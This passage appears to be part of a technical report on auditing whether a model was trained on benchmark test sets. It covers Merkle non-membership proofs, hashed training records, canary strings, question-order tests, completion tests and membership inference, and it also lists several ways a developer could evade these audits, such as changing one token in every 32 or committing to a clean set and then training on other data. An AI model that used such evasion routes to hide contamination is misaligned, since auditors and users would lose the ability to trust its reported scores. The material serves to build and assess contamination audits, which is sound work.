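If the test is older than the model, the group needs another way to show that it didn't train on it. A non-membership proof shows that an item is absent from a committed set. The group hashes each training image, sorts the digests and builds a Merkle tree from the sorted list. Suppose the tree has four leaves and the regulator asks about a test image with the digest 73…:

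```
position     1       2       3       4
digest      1c…     4b…     9e…     d2…
                        ^
                 73… would go here
```

The group sends the digests in positions 2 and 3 with their inclusion proofs. The regulator checks the proofs and sees that the two digests are next to each other, with 73… falling between them. If the list is sorted, 73… can't be anywhere else, so the image isn't in the set. In a tree of a million images, the two proofs have 20 hashes each and total 1,280 bytes. The proofs for 10,000 test images total 12.8 megabytes. The full list of digests is only 32 megabytes, so it may be simpler to send that.

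A cheating group could put 73… at the end of the list and still show that 4b… and 9e… are neighbours. So someone has to check the order of the whole list once, or the group has to prove in zero knowledge that it is sorted. If the group salts its digests, the regulator can't look up its own test image. Instead of salting, the group could build the tree from keyed tags like those that let hospitals find shared patients.

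A valid proof shows that the committed set does not contain the item in that exact form. The group could still produce the proof after training on a re-saved copy of the test image, or on a web page containing the test question if it hashed whole pages. It could also have trained on a French translation of the question or a reworded version, since even "Which lung has three lobes?" and "Which of the two lungs is divided into three lobes?" have unrelated digests.

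Searching for shorter passages catches some of these copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character passages from a question, one starting at each word, and counts how many appear in the training text. It labels the question "clean" if fewer than 20% appear and "dirty" if at least 80% do. This method can find a question copied into a web page, but not one that has been translated. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a "blurred target" for a similar reason. A text outside the training data can overlap heavily with it, while a paraphrase of a training text may not match any of it.

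A non-membership proof also applies only to the committed set, so the group could commit to a clean set and then train on the test images as well. The proof is evidence about the model only when combined with a completeness claim, supported by evidence that every training step used only committed data.

### Inclusion and exclusion queries

Liu and Sharma's signed chain of training updates can support both parts of this argument. A verifier can ask whether a particular text was in the training data (an inclusion query) or absent from it (an exclusion query). To allow these queries, the attesting program hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch, where L is 32 in their example code.

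The program uses a rolling hash, which treats the tokens as digits of a large number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. In a toy version with L = 3, base 10 and the prime 101, the tokens 4, 7 and 2 make 472, which leaves a remainder of 68. If the next token is 5, the program drops the 4 and appends the 5 to get 725, which leaves 18. It can calculate the new remainder from the previous one without rereading the whole passage.

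To look up a test question, the verifier hashes each 32-token passage in it and searches the records for a match. Identical passages always have the same hash, so the search finds exact copies even in the middle of a longer document. Different passages occasionally share a hash, which causes a false match but can't make the search miss a copy.

Liu and Sharma's public website for certified runs stores the training hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table with the same kind of one-sided error. Adding a hash switches on a few bits in the table. If any of the bits for a test passage are off, the table does not contain its hash. If all of them are on, the table probably contains it, but other passages may have switched on the same bits. Neither search works on questions shorter than 32 tokens, and a developer could evade both by changing one token in every 32.

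Which queries a verifier can check depends on what the developer discloses:

| What the developer opens | Can a verifier check the training data? | Can a verifier check that a test question is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights only | No | Yes |
| Only answers from a server | No | No |

A developer can therefore keep its training data private and still let others check it for test questions. But the verifier needs the final weights to confirm that the records belong to this model. The verifier must also check the starting weights separately, because a base model that had memorized the test could pass.

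Random replays can easily miss a small test set, just as they can miss a small number of poisoned documents. If a developer secretly trained once on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K in batches of 32, replaying a random 1% of training steps would miss all of the questions 66% of the time. If one large batch held the whole benchmark, the replay would miss it 99% of the time. Choi and colleagues consider such gaps unavoidable in any check that takes much less computation than the original training.

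### Canaries and the order of questions

The model's behaviour can also provide evidence that it trained on a test set. Some test makers add a random string, called a canary, to their files. The string should appear nowhere else, so a model that predicts it unusually well probably trained on the file.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain how to put a limit on false alarms. The test maker picks the canary at random from a set of possible strings and publishes only that one. Later, it measures the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the canary, the canary is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the first k places is at most

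k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible strings. For example, if the canary comes fifth out of 1,000, the false-positive rate for that cut-off is at most 0.5%. The test maker should commit to the full set beforehand. Otherwise it could fill the set afterwards with strings that the model finds especially hard to predict.

Finding no sign of a test set's canary string in a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test set. The developer may have removed the string and kept the questions, or copied the questions from a website that had already removed it.

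In 2024, Oren and colleagues proposed a method that uses the order of a test set's questions to detect whether a model was trained on it. If the model never saw the file and the order is arbitrary, the published order should be no easier to predict than a shuffled one, and the chance that it is easier than all of 99 random shuffles is 1%. The method doesn't work for questions that go from easy to hard, unless the test maker shuffles them before publishing. A developer can defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

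### Guessing from the model's answers

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular record. The simplest attacks use unusually low loss as the sign. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that these have high false-positive rates, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. It describes a stricter standard, in which an attack is measured by how many training records it finds while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the records the model didn't train on. On 10,000 clean test questions, an attack with that false-positive rate would still flag about ten, and one with a rate of 5% would flag about 500.

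Detecting whether a model trained on a given record is harder for large models. They train on more data, often with fewer passes, so each record leaves a weaker trace. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), recent methods therefore combine signals from many records to test a whole dataset.

A common test for contaminated benchmarks gives a model the start of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. Anand measured the test's false-positive rate on seven open models, using 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 that the models had probably not seen. The table shows the rates for exact completions and for completions with similar wording (a score of at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match in the same order).

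| Share of the problem shown | Exact completion | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", so a model given the first 80% of a problem may have only a few predictable words left to complete. Three of the models could have been trained on the 2025 problems, but all seven came out before the 2026 contest. Exact completion still flagged 6.2% of the 2026 problems when the models were given the first 80%.

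The test also seems to miss contamination. An earlier study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, and the model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and it completed only 2.6%. Anand notes that this result is consistent with missed contamination but doesn't prove it. This matters to the hospital's regulator because fine-tuning may hide evidence that the base model learned the benchmark.

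Comparing models reduces the false alarms. Anand counted a completion only if models from other families typically could not produce anything close to it. At 60%, this left 11.4% of MATH-500 flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with less than 2% for each model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

### How many questions a test needs

A result of "no contamination found" may only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite a study of 25 models in which contamination audits gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. They also give a rough formula for the number of questions, m, that an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting contamination with a 5% false-positive rate:

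m ≈ (2.486 / (α · e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e is how far apart seen and unseen questions score on average, measured in standard deviations. If e is 0.5, the formula gives:

| Share of the benchmark seen | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99 |
| 10% | About 2,500 |
| 1% | About 247,000 |

Under these assumptions, MATH-500 has too few questions for the test to detect exposure to 10% of them. The formula is least reliable when the required number of questions is small. In the researchers' experiments, the formula failed in all nine settings that passed their validity checks, and simulating the actual test gave safer estimates.

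In another experiment, they trained a small language model on benchmark questions that they had copied exactly, paraphrased or rewritten with the words in a different order. Exact copies left the strongest traces, followed by paraphrases. Behavioural tests can therefore sometimes detect a reworded question that an exact hash would miss.

### Why membership inference is not proof

To prove that a model trained on a text, an accuser has to show that the model would rarely behave the same way if it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference can't show this for a commercial model, because the accuser would need to know how models behave when trained on all the same data except that text. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data and couldn't afford to train such models anyway.

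As substitutes, researchers have compared the text with articles published after the model's training cut-off and with unpublished drafts. The newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Drafts have a different problem, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A model that never saw the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia all mention it.

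Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often wrongly flag records as training data when they only resemble a training record. They describe how a company accused of using sensitive data could cite these errors in court to discredit the auditor.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some evidence from the model's behaviour, such as random canaries and long verbatim output. If a short prompt makes the model produce 50 tokens of unpredictable text from the test set, coincidence is very unlikely.

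The regulator can also set up a fair comparison before it publishes a test. It could write 2,000 questions, commit to all of them, publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest secret. If a model later has a lower loss on the published half, the regulator can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The model might have learned from web discussions of the questions rather than from the test file. That would also inflate its score, so the comparison can show that the score is unreliable even if it can't show that the developer trained on the file.

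### Using both kinds of evidence

When training data are public, researchers can compare them with the model's behaviour. Anand searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, for MATH-500 problems and found a 15-word passage from 183 of the 346 problems long enough to check. Its successor, Olmo 3, did not complete these problems more often than the others. The similar-wording test flagged 1 of 28 problems that appeared in a large collection of web text, compared with 16 of 163 that appeared in neither source. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark questions from part of its data, but it suggests that completion tests are a poor substitute for searching the data when they are available.

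The regulator can use each kind of evidence to decide what to make of the other:

| Training records | No trace in the model's behaviour | Trace in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Every step accounted for, test absent | Good evidence of a clean score | Check for reworded questions, a contaminated base model or a false alarm |
| Test present | Score still suspect, because the model may have learned without memorizing | Strong evidence of contamination |
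| Incomplete or missing | Weak evidence of a clean score | Reason to demand the records |

If the hospital group's records are complete and don't include the test set, but the model still shows a trace of it, the regulator can run the same check on the base model. A similar trace there would suggest that the contamination happened before the group began its own training.
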